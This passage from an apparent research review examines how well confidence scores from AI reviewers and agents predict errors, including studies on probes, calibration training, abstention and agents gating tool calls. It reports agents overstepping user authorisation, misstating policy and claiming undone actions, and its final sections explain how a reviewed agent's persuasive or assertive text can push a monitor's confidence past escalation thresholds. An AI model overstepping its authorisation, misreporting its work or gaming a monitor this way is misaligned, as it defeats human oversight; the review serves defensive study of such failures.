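The largest accuracy gain that Tian and colleagues report is Mistral Nemo's, from 20% to 67%. That is still well below the majority vote's accuracy, so Mistral Nemo would have done better to copy the vote. GPT-4o as fuser overruled the majority 118 times and was wrong in 112 of those cases. DeepSeek-R1 did worse as a fuser than alone, and its calibration error rose from 0.12 to 0.21. An operator would therefore have to test the fuser as carefully as the reviewers. Every action would also need a call to each judge plus one to the fuser. The fuser can't be expected to catch a mistake that every judge shares, since their explanations would all support it.

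### What a probe adds

A probe needs far less compute than an ensemble if the operator runs the reviewer on their own machines. Radharapu and colleagues fitted linear probes that turn the judge's activations, read from a middle layer at the last token, into a probability that the verdict is right. They chose the weights that minimized the Brier score, and they fitted and tested the probes on separate parts of a collection of about 23,000 answer pairs. They also had the judge express its uncertainty in words before giving its verdict, so that the probe could use any doubt in the text.

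On pairs with objectively correct answers, the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge had a calibration error of 0.131 with stated confidence, 0.208 with ten samples and 0.025 with the probe. The probe took about a tenth as much computation as the ten samples.

Some of this improvement carried over to new data. On JudgeBench, which was not used to fit the probes, the probes were better calibrated than stated confidence for seven of eight judges and about equal for the eighth. On RewardBench, an easier collection made up largely of chat, they were worse for all eight. The judges were right so often on RewardBench that their high stated confidence happened to be nearly accurate, while the probes, fitted to harder cases, gave confidence estimates that were too low.

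For triage, the probe's advantage is smaller than its calibration suggests. Its AUROC on JudgeBench ranged from 2.4 points below that of stated confidence to 5.6 points above it, depending on the judge. The probe was also trained on thousands of checked verdicts, while stated confidence was not recalibrated on such data. An operator with that many checked verdicts could recalibrate stated confidence too, which would make the comparison fairer. The operator may also have to refit the probe whenever the reviewer changes, because new training can change where the activations hold the information.

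In the *Rewarding Doubt* experiment, a probe trained on TriviaQA ranked answers much less accurately on other kinds of questions. Its AUROC was 0.817 on TriviaQA but only 0.551 on medical exam questions and 0.537 on common-sense questions, where guessing would score 0.5. An operator who looked only at the TriviaQA results would have had no warning of this drop.

### Training a model to report honest probabilities

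Developers can instead train the model so that its written confidence is useful. The training needs a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score when the model reports its true chance of being right.

The Brier score is such a rule. Suppose a verdict has a 70% chance of being right. A stated confidence of 0.70 has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.30² + 0.3 × 0.70² = 0.21. For 0.99 the average penalty is 0.29, and for 0.50 it is 0.25. In general, if p is the true chance and q the stated confidence, the average penalty is

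p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is smallest when q = p.

Damani and colleagues subtract this penalty from the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The average total reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

A model that reports its true chance p of being right earns p². Since p² grows with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance.

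Some proper scoring rules lack this property when added to the reward for correctness. The logarithmic rule, for example, gives log(q) for a correct answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. With the correctness reward added, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns an average of 0.5 + log(0.5), or about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. A reviewer with many possible verdicts could therefore learn to give wrong ones on purpose when a case is hard.

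Bani-Harouni and colleagues use the logarithmic rule without this problem. The model first writes its answer, which training treats as fixed, and the reward affects only the confidence it writes afterwards. Under this rule, a wrong answer loses 4.6 points at a confidence of 0.99 but 0.8 at 0.55. This design would suit a reviewer whose verdicts are already acceptable, because the developer could improve its confidence without changing the verdicts. With Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, accuracy stayed at 63%, while calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, higher than any of the methods in the earlier comparison.

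Asking a model to think more about its uncertainty improves calibration much less than training it with RLCR. Damani and colleagues took a model trained only for correctness and told it to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with RLCR reached 0.09 without the analysis and 0.03 with it.

### Training needs examples of doubt

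A model can't learn when to state low confidence if its training data contains almost no examples of it. Cacioli's experiment shows this most directly. Cacioli preregistered the method and success criteria, then had Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The number of correct answers set a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then fine-tuned the model, aiming to teach it to state that target after a single attempt.

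The registered version failed, with AUROC falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy dropping by 7.6 percentage points. Cacioli had kept only questions for which the model's most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. This removed 893 questions, nearly all of those with low targets, and the model learned to write 95% for almost everything.

After seeing the first result, Cacioli restored those questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. But the model now stated only two confidence levels. It stated 5% on about half of the test questions and got 22% of them right, and it stated 95% on the other half and got 77% right. An operator who sent the 5% half to a person would still have to accept a 23% error rate on the rest. Accuracy was again about 7.5 points lower than before the training.

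The paper gives an AUROC of 0.999 for agreement across ten samples, but it calculates this by counting how many of the ten answers were correct, which requires the answer key. An operator reviewing a new action can count only how often the verdicts agree. The figure therefore doesn't show that operators could get a near-perfect signal from ten samples, or that the trained confidence is just a way to approximate that signal with less compute.

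Reinforcement learning has a related difficulty with confidence values that a model rarely uses. In September 2026, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reported that, before any calibration training, three open reasoning models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of the responses were wrong. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to the rewards for what it writes, and the paper proves that the adjustment for any confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model produces it. Training therefore barely changes how often a model gives a value that appears once in a thousand responses, even if that value would earn a high reward. Qwen3-8B still showed the effect after RLCR training. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its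 average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The remedy is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each answer is the average of the success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 0.80 and the wrong ones 0.30. The training set contains equal numbers of examples for each target, so low confidence is no longer rare. The model learns from wrong answers only what confidence to state, not how to reason. With this step, RLCR's AUROC on maths rose from 0.824 to 0.863, and calibration error fell from 0.145 to 0.086.

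The evidence that RLCR alone fails to improve ranking is weaker. The paper's training curves show AUROC staying flat during RLCR, but its main results show AUROC rising from 0.719 to 0.824 without the extra step.

### Whether the gains hold outside the training tasks

Reviewers encounter new tools and new kinds of command, so the most important result is how much of the improvement carries over to other tasks. The next table compares each model before and after calibration training.

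| Training | AUROC, training task | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, training task | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rewarding Doubt* on trivia | 0.59 → 0.86 | Medical: 0.51 → 0.66; common sense: 0.54 → 0.64 | 0.35 → 0.02 | Medical: 0.45 → 0.11; common sense: 0.28 → 0.29 |
| RLCR on HotpotQA | 0.54 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.68 | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.40 → 0.21 |
| RLCR on maths | 0.56 → 0.67 | 0.53 → 0.60 | 0.39 → 0.10 | 0.45 → 0.25 |
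| Fine-tuning, then RLCR, on maths | 0.72 → 0.86 | 0.66 → 0.71 | 0.34 → 0.09 | 0.47 → 0.18 |

In every row, ranking also improved on tasks the model was not trained on, so the models learned something that applies beyond the training questions. Calibration transferred less completely. The model trained on HotpotQA ranked almost as well on other tasks as on HotpotQA, but its calibration error was seven times as high, so an operator would still have to test the threshold on their own cases.

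The type of training also matters. Fine-tuning without the reinforcement learning that follows it in the last row brought confidence closer to actual accuracy on average, cutting calibration error on other tasks from 0.47 to 0.25. But it made confidence worse at finding mistakes, lowering AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61.

The best result outside the training tasks was a modest AUROC of 0.71. At that level, the system simulated by Yona and colleagues had to withhold about half of its correct answers. All of these experiments used models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, and the tasks were questions with checkable answers. Training is the most promising way to improve stated confidence, but these experiments don't show whether a reviewer trained on questions would report lower confidence when it misjudges a shell command.

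### Letting the reviewer answer "unsure"

An operator could avoid numbers and tell the reviewer to answer "unsure" when it can't decide. The evidence on whether models use this option well comes from tests of answering questions or following instructions, not tests of judging.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer. Some of these lacked necessary information, and others rested on a false premise or left the user's intention unclear. In one example, the user asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The main measure was the share of these questions on which the model declined to give a definite answer, for example by asking for clarification or pointing out what was missing.

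No model did well across all the datasets, and larger models did barely better than small ones. Two models with additional reasoning training abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They abstained less even on maths and science questions, the subjects they were trained on. Letting one of them reason for longer made its answers more accurate but did not improve abstention, and on one dataset made it worse.

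The reasoning often contained doubt that the final answer left out. In principle, an operator could escalate an action to a human whenever the reviewer's reasoning contains doubt. But when Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, they also counted the model as abstaining on more questions that it should have answered. The problem was worst in a model trained to write "Wait" and criticize itself at length.

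Later work mostly agrees that models detect when a question can't be answered but answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have an internal representation of whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) attributes this to training on solvable problems, which rewards a model for always finishing with an answer. It found that a two-sentence instruction to answer only if the given information is sufficient changes this behaviour markedly. Kirichenko and colleagues also got models to abstain more often with a prompt that described when not to answer, without much increase in needless abstentions. An operator who offers "unsure" as a verdict should therefore describe when to use it.

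The harm from reasoning training is common but not universal. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, but four of the six pairs accounted for most of that result. The reasoning models identified the missing information early but kept writing at length. According to the title, rewarding shorter reasoning improved abstention.

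The test most like the branch deletion involves robots. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six models 6,069 pairs of an image and an instruction. The models declined 41.3% of the time when the instruction referred to an object that wasn't in the image, but only 2.6% of the time when it was unclear which object the instruction meant. Higher reasoning settings made models in the GPT-5.4 family decline less often. "Clean up old branches" is similarly unclear about which branches it means, and a reviewer that behaved like these models would almost never answer "unsure".

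Unlike an "unsure" verdict, a stated number lets the operator rank actions by how doubtful the reviewer is. If the reviewer says "unsure" on one action in a thousand, the operator can change the prompt but has no score for selecting the next fifty most doubtful actions. Reasoning models may also be better at giving numbers than at abstaining. On the life-expectancy questions of Michael and colleagues, reasoning models' stated confidence followed the true probability much more closely than that of ordinary chat models. If the reviewer reasons before it judges, the operator should ask for a number with every verdict and treat "unsure" as an additional reason to escalate.

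## Whether findings about text judgments hold for agent actions

Most comparisons of confidence methods so far use models that answer questions or judge text, and even research on gating agents' decisions often tests text. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) describes an agent whose confident decisions take effect at once while a person reviews the rest. But its test data are answers from a 2-billion-parameter model, and about 98% of the questions ask for a fact from a given passage. The best method, a probe, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.88. This result is weak evidence of how well a probe would pick out a bad shell command.

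### What changes when the item is an action

An answer to a factual question is right or wrong as soon as the model gives it, but an action's effect may appear many steps later. Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, the simulated household, where a built-in planner shows after each step whether the agent has moved further from its goal. When runs by Qwen3.5-9B contained an error, the first one came about a third of the way through on average, and the agent's average stated confidence in that action was 0.86. Only 10% of the runs with errors succeeded. In about 60% of the runs with errors, the agent got back to where it had been before the error, but undoing the damage used up steps it needed for the task.

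More than one action can also be right. To clean up old branches, an agent could delete them, archive them first or ask which ones the user means. In *DelegationBench* (2026), two people labelled 200 tool calls, which are an agent's requests to run a function with particular arguments. They agreed well on which calls were safe, with a kappa of 0.794 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). They agreed much less on which calls were correct, with a kappa of 0.173, although they gave the same label to 95.5% of calls. One of them marked eight calls incorrect and the other marked none, mainly because they treated safer substitutes for the expected call differently. An AUROC compares correct calls with incorrect ones, so here it would depend entirely on eight calls that only one of the two people considered wrong.

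Harm can also come from something the agent didn't do. If an agent refunds a customer without first checking who they are, the refund call may still have the right order number and amount. A reviewer that judges only this call can be correctly confident that it matches the request and still miss the skipped identity check. Harmful actions are rare in ordinary use, so a study needs a very large sample or planted cases to measure how well confidence detects them.

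### Correct, successful or authorised

A confidence of 0.92 in an action can refer to at least three different outcomes.

| What the confidence predicts | In the branch example | How a researcher can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The call is correct | The command deletes the branches that match the pattern | Run it, or compare it with a reference call |
| The task will succeed | The repository ends up without old branches | Test the final state |
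| The action is authorised and safe | The user meant the remote branches, and nobody still needs them | Compare the action with what the user allowed and what it damaged |

The branch deletion could pass the first two checks and fail the third. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measures how often successful runs contain other faults. GPT-5 checked the full transcripts of runs that τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for an airline and a shop, had counted as successes. The share with at least one violation ranged from 27% to 78%. Some agents broke company policy, and others misstated it or claimed to have done things they hadn't. The count also includes milder faults, such as leaving a customer's question unanswered, so it doesn't measure how often agents caused harm.

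### Agents that predict their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured how well models predict task success. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, in which an agent has to change several files in a real software project and the result is judged by running tests. One copy of a model wrote the patch, and another copy estimated the chance that it would succeed. The second copy made estimates before the work began, with only the task and the repository; after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps; and at the end, with the finished patch. It could read files but couldn't run the tests.

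| Model | Tasks solved | Average prediction from the patch | AUROC before the work | AUROC from the patch | AUROC when told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Gemini's average predicted success rate was 77%, but it succeeded only 22% of the time. Its confidence was also barely better than chance at distinguishing working patches from broken ones, with an AUROC of 0.51.

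All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work began than after seeing the patch, although they had less information. With 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the estimator from how hard the task is. During the work, confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

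The last column comes from a prompt that told the estimator to look for bugs instead of asking whether the patch was correct. In one task, the agent had to make a website return a new identifier, and its patch, which failed, added the identifier to a list of fields to fetch. The estimator gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct under the ordinary prompt. Under the bug-hunting prompt, it identified that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the output, and its estimate was 25%.

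Across the three models, the ordinary prompt produced a confidence of at least 0.70 for 72% of the failing patches, compared with 45% for the bug-hunting prompt. An operator who sent patches scoring below 0.70 to a person would therefore have caught many more failures with the bug-hunting prompt. For GPT, however, that prompt lowered confidence almost equally on working patches (11 points) and failing ones (12 points). Fitting a standard correction curve to the original scores gave a much lower calibration error (0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt). Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more on failing patches than on working ones (18 points against 5 for Gemini, 16 against 8 for Claude), which would help triage, but neither difference was statistically significant. The bug-hunting prompt also more than doubled the cost per patch.

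These results concern finished patches, and developers have since replaced all three models. A reviewer that judges single commands has an easier task in one respect, because it doesn't have to predict how a long piece of work will turn out.

### A second model that scores tool calls

Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, scored individual actions, mostly tool calls and pieces of code, from five anonymized agents. They labeled each action as correct or incorrect by running it or comparing it with a reference, without using an LLM judge. A smaller open model, usually Qwen3-32B, received the agent's context and tool descriptions, along with the proposed call. Software then read the smaller model's token probabilities in up to four ways.

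| Readout | What the software computes | Error it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The probability of "yes" against "no" when the prompt asks whether the call is correct | A call that is wrong as a whole |
| Teacher forcing | The probability of the exact argument values in the call | A wrong value |
| Request-PMI | How much the user's request raises the probability of those values | A value that the request doesn't support |
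| Tool-choice competition | Whether the chosen function is more probable than similar ones | The wrong function |

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. For an argument value v, the third readout is

log P(v, given the full context) − log P(v, given the context without the request).

Suppose an agent passes "main" as a branch name, and the second model gives this value a probability of 0.60 with the user's request and 0.50 without it. The difference in log probability is log(0.60/0.50), or about 0.18. It is small because "main" is a common branch name, which is likely even without the request. If the agent passes "login-fix", with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.001, the difference is log(300), or about 5.7, so the request strongly supports the value. Teacher forcing alone would have rated "main" higher, because it would have compared only the probabilities with the request, 0.60 and 0.30.

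Zhao and colleagues tested whether token probabilities add anything by changing only how they read Qwen3-32B's confidence. The probability of its verdict token had a higher AUROC than the confidence it stated as a number from 0 to 100 on all six datasets, by 0.09 to 0.18 on five and by 0.02 on the sixth. Radharapu and colleagues, however, found that the stated number did better on pairs of answers. The tasks and models differ, but one likely reason for the opposite results is that Qwen gave its verdict in a single token, before any written reasoning could commit it to an answer. An operator who can read token probabilities should therefore try asking for the verdict before any explanation.

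Repeated sampling was as weak for two of the agents as it was for some text judges. These agents produced the same call in 94% to 96% of repeated samples, so agreement between samples had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for readouts based on argument values. For two other agents, whose calls varied more, sampling reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.81, and the second model didn't clearly beat it.

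The second model's verdict had its largest advantage over the agent's own stated confidence on 139 solutions to hard programming problems, with an AUROC of 0.825 against 0.598. For this test, Zhao and colleagues used a large open model instead of Qwen3-32B. On five other datasets, Qwen's verdict beat the agent's stated confidence by only 0.022 on average. Request-PMI did better on one set of single tool calls, where it beat the stated confidence of three agents by 0.07 to 0.28. A small second model can therefore help, but the 0.825 isn't evidence that a small one is enough.

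### What the scores do for triage

Zhao and colleagues then accepted the half of the items with the highest confidence and left the other half for review. BFCL, xLAM and NESTFUL are collections of function-calling tasks, and τ²-bench is a successor to τ-bench. In two of the tests, the researchers planted one wrong call in each run.

| Test | Accuracy over all items | Accuracy in the accepted half |
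|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 69.2% | 74.3% |
| xLAM | 36.7% | 52.4% |
| xLAM, planted errors | 54.2% | 84.3% |
| NESTFUL, planted errors | 61.3% | 83.2% |
| τ²-bench, whole tasks | 77.2% | 86.7% |

The gains were largest on planted errors, which may be easier to spot than an agent's own mistakes. With natural errors on BFCL, a person would check half of the calls, and about a quarter of the unchecked calls would still be wrong. The scores are more useful to a team with a fixed number of checks. With one check per run, checking the call with the lowest confidence score repaired the planted error 92% of the time on xLAM, compared with 42% for a random call. On NESTFUL, the figures were 65% and 40%.

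No single readout worked everywhere. On NESTFUL, where one call's output feeds the next, teacher forcing had an AUROC of 0.643 and the verdict 0.594. On another BFCL set, the verdict had 0.711 and teacher forcing 0.549. The average of the two was never more than 0.019 below the best available score, while either one alone could be about 0.17 or more below it. The average needs some labelled examples. In some settings the wrong calls are the more probable ones, because the agent has used a common value where the task needed an unusual one. An operator who didn't notice this and reverse the score would send the correct calls to a person and let the wrong ones run.

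The method did worst on omissions. In one BFCL set, which withholds a required argument, the verdict's AUROC was 0.517, close to guessing. The agent's own confidence did about the same, at 0.528. A trained combination of readouts reached 0.697 on the calls that had arguments to score, so the probabilities still contained some information. Zhao and colleagues describe τ²-bench as the one benchmark where the method fails, because most of its errors are steps the agent should have taken but didn't. τ²-bench has no labels for whether individual calls are correct, so the gain in the table applies only to whole tasks.

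Their claims cover only actions that someone could judge by reading the call, the request and the tool description. The branch deletion is outside that limit if the deciding fact is that a colleague still needs one of the branches, because that fact isn't in the context.

The researchers also showed the agent the score after each step. On a set of shell tasks, this raised the success rate from 39.9% to 51.8%, while random numbers in place of the scores gave 44.0%. On AppWorld, success rose from 59.5% to 73.1%, but random numbers did about as well, at 72.7%. The code that agents write for AppWorld usually stops with an error message when something goes wrong. In recorded runs of the shell tasks, by contrast, half of the wrong steps returned normal-looking output, and in those steps an outside score could give the agent new information.

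### Confidence in a whole run

Multiplying an agent's confidences in its steps doesn't reliably give the chance that the task will succeed, because errors in a run are rarely independent. If they were independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 50 steps without an error about 61% of the time. Lin and colleagues show with a small example that even perfect calibration at each step isn't enough. In the example, two steps each succeed half the time and the agent always reports 0.50, so the product is 0.25. But the task succeeds half the time if both steps succeed or fail together, and never if one succeeds exactly when the other fails. In ALFWorld, the product of Qwen3.5-9B's average accuracies over the first 20 steps was 49%, but 62% of runs reached that point without an error.

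In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a simple weighted formula to predict whether an agent's final answer was right. Its inputs were 48 statistics computed from the token probabilities of the whole run, such as how confidence changes between steps and how much it varies within a step. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the formula had an AUROC of 0.706, compared with 0.593 for the agent's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, calibration error fell from 0.656 to 0.031, but AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. Much of the drop in calibration error may come from learning that the agents usually fail. The agents used tools, but seven of the eight benchmarks consist of factual or reasoning questions. The score also requires the whole run, so it comes too late to stop an action.

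A score available during a run should at least predict success better than the step number does. Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely the task was to succeed, then compared the answers with a formula that used only the number of steps taken.

| Agent and task | AUROC, stated chance of success | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.755 |
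| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.768 |

In ALFWorld, successful runs tend to finish early and failing ones continue towards the 50-step limit, so a high step number suggests failure. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 means it was usually more confident in runs that failed. On HotpotQA's multi-document questions, where most runs took about three steps, the difference between the two scores was too small to be conclusive. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence predicted outcomes better than the step number on the same questions, but it was too high at every step. Whether an agent's forecast adds anything to the step number therefore depends on the task and the model.

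The errors in Qwen's forecast also change during a run. In ALFWorld, the forecast was 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. These errors would partly cancel in a single average. A fixed threshold would stop the agent too often at the start and too rarely near the end, when the agent was most likely to be failing.

### Training step confidence on the final outcome

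The calibration training in the previous section rewarded a model for confidence that matched whether its answer was right. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) also used the Brier score as a reward, but scored the confidence at each step against whether the whole task succeeded, so every step in a run gets the same label. Hathidara chose this target because several actions can be right at any step, which makes it hard to label each action separately.

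Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded runs from two text-based game environments and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The last column below gives the AUROC of a formula using only the step number and the length of the agent's output.

| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
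| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

Training made the agent's confidence much better at ranking steps, but the simple formula did even better in two of the three environments. Some of the improvement remained after Hathidara removed the effect of step number and length, so the agent had learned more than its position in the run.

A second experiment trained the agent while it acted in ALFWorld. Over the first three steps, where the step number has almost no predictive value, AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, depending on the reward version. Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. But only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, and the agent's average confidence fell from 0.475 to 0.16 or less, so much of the improvement in calibration came from the agent learning to predict failure.

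Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. Training brought no measurable improvement on these comparisons in ALFWorld, where the agent had become better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts. In TextWorld, comparisons within a task did improve over the first three steps. An operator could use such a signal to give a whole task to a person at the start, but not to identify the one command in a run that needs checking. The labels also miss some harms. If an agent deletes a colleague's branch and still completes its task, training treats the deletion as a step that deserved high confidence.

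Filtering by confidence can still remove many failed runs before anyone relies on them. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested a method called experiential confidence estimation on reasoning, coding and agent tasks. Withholding the least confident 10% of results raised accuracy among the rest by 4.8 percentage points on average. With Gemini 3.5 Flash on AppWorld, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 89.2%, which implies that nearly all the withheld runs were failures. About half of all failures still went through.

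As with the critic Vasudev and colleagues tested, a good ranking doesn't guarantee a better outcome. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) reports tests with small models in which confidence separated good proposals from bad ones well, but using it to trigger replacements changed no task outcome and took several times as many model calls. A replacement can help only when the original proposal was wrong, so a test with few errors may not show a benefit even when the method works. Tests on rare harmful actions have the same problem.

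### How little of this evidence concerns harm

*Proxy Confidence* mainly measures whether actions are correct. The studies by Kaddour and colleagues, Zhang, Xiong and Wu, and Hathidara measure whether a task or answer succeeds, and the forecasts that Lin and colleagues tested are also about success. None of these studies labels actions as authorised or harmful.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) helps estimate how much that matters. Zhang, Li and colleagues built 286 tasks around documented cases of agents doing more than their users asked. In one example, a user asks which emails could be archived or deleted, and the agent archives and deletes some of them itself. Four models with different settings and agent software produced 6,864 runs. The agent overstepped its authorisation in 19.2% of all runs and in 19.1% of the runs that completed the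 task. Using a perfect predictor of completion to allow only the runs that would finish would therefore have left the rate of overstepping almost unchanged.

Because the tasks recreate situations that tempt agents to overstep, the 19% rate doesn't estimate how often they overstep in everyday use. Checking only for damage would miss many cases of overstepping, since 36.6% came from tasks in which it did no direct harm to safety or privacy. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked the user something before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. The agents chose when to ask, so this doesn't prove that asking caused the difference.

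A few studies do score risk or safety directly. *NEXUS* (2026) estimates the probability that an agent's plan is unsafe and uses it to decide when to escalate. The estimate comes from nine features of the plan, such as its length and whether it includes irreversible steps, not from a reviewer's confidence in a verdict. Its benchmark has 428 synthetic cases, with about 64 for the final test. Two very different pairs of thresholds gave almost the same results on those cases, so the results provide too little evidence to choose a threshold for real use.

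*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) comes closest to testing whether a safety signal carries over from judging to acting. It used probes to read a safety score from three models' activations, first when each model judged an action and then when it had to act. When the models had to act, the scores still separated safe from unsafe cases almost perfectly, with AUROCs between 0.997 and 1.000 in the examples it reports. But the threshold set on judgments gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe cases) between 0.50 and 0.52, no better than guessing. Resetting only the threshold, using 24 labelled cases from the action setting, raised balanced accuracy to between 0.92 and 1.00. The 96 test cases were similar to those 24, so real actions may be much harder to separate. Even in this favourable test, an operator who had set the threshold on text judgments would have had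 to reset it using labelled actions, including unsafe ones.

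## Whether the reviewed agent can raise the reviewer's confidence

A threshold set on labelled actions works only while new actions resemble the labelled ones. The reviewed agent can make its actions look different to the reviewer without changing what it does, because many reviewers also read text that the agent wrote. Suppose the agent adds "these branches are merged and no longer needed" to its delete command. If it never checked that claim, the deletion is no safer, but the reviewer may be more confident in "allow".

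The agent may write fluently because it was trained to, without aiming to mislead anyone. It may argue for a particular action, for instance after a refusal. Or its developers may have trained it with a reviewer's approval as the reward, which makes it more likely to produce whatever wins approval.

A confidence threshold becomes unreliable when an agent's writing improves but its actions don't. If an older agent explained itself clumsily whenever it was confused, the reviewer could treat clumsy writing as a warning. A newer agent that explains everything equally well gives no such warning, so the reviewer gives its mistakes higher confidence scores than similar mistakes in the labelled set.

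Deliberate justification is more harmful because an agent has most reason to defend actions that look questionable, so its arguments raise the reviewer's confidence mainly in the actions that a person should check.

When an agent is trained for the reviewer's approval, each update makes it more likely to repeat what scored well, including bad outputs that the reviewer mistook for good ones. The labelled cases date from before this training, so they contain few of the bad outputs that the agent learns to produce this way.

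### A shift too small to change a verdict

The reviewed agent's text can push the reviewer's confidence past a threshold even when it is too weak to change the verdict. Suppose a reviewer wrongly allows 20 harmful actions, 4 with confidence of at least 0.90, 12 with confidence between 0.80 and 0.90, and 4 with lower confidence. If a person checks every action scored below 0.90, they see 16 of the 20. If the agent's text then adds 0.10 to every score, they see only 4. Confident errors rise from 4 to 16, although the reviewer's verdicts stay the same. A study that counted only reversed verdicts would miss this effect.

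Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured such shifts in eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Each model chose the better of two answers, then chose again after the researchers made a change that shouldn't matter, such as adding an invented citation or a claim that most people preferred one answer. For citations, claimed majorities, emotional tone and answer order, the typical model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts, about as often as it changed its verdict. Sending the same prompt twice moved the probability by only 0.003.

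Some of these shifts lowered confidence in the answer with the addition. A claimed majority pulled several models towards the answer it favoured, but an invented citation pushed them away from the answer that included it. The typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer, and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. An operator can't assume that authoritative-sounding text will always help the agent.

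The same experiment gives some support for escalating when confidence is low. In most of the tests, the models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.60, but only 3% of those above 0.90. The tests of citations and emotional tone were the exceptions. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut the typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and many of the verdicts it changed had been confident. However, the original answers differed mainly in clarity, and an emotional rewrite may make an answer less clear, so part of that drop could reflect sound judgment.

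Lukassen and colleagues found no link between a model's calibration and its resistance to these additions. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) found that the best-calibrated of 18 judges was easily swayed by text addressed to it, while another with almost the same calibration error was not. A calibration test uses a fixed set of cases, so it can't show how different wording would change the scores.

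Assertive wording from an agent could shift the reviewer's confidence enough to cross a threshold. With an ordinary prompt, the judges in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) shifted their outcome probabilities by roughly 0.04 to 0.11 when one answer sounded more certain. A shift of 0.06 would take "allow, 0.85" past a threshold of 0.90. One alternative prompt kept the shift below about 0.02, so the effect depends on the operator's prompt as well as the agent's wording. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) reports that persuasive phrasing can also raise the scores judges give to maths solutions.

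Stronger judges are less easily swayed. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a measure of bias towards padded answers was 0.547 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and about 0.13 for much stronger ones. Lukassen and colleagues found that none of five language models from 2026 had a clear bias towards a claimed majority, although emotional tone still affected them. They recorded only verdicts for those models, so they could have missed smaller shifts in confidence.

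### Evidence that moves the decision more than the number

Material that looks like evidence can change what a model does while barely changing the probability it states. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested 12 frontier models on questions that nobody could answer in advance, such as whether a share would close higher in ten trading days. A model could give a probability, search the web or decline, and declining was the right choice.

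| What the model saw | Share of decisions to answer |
|---|---|
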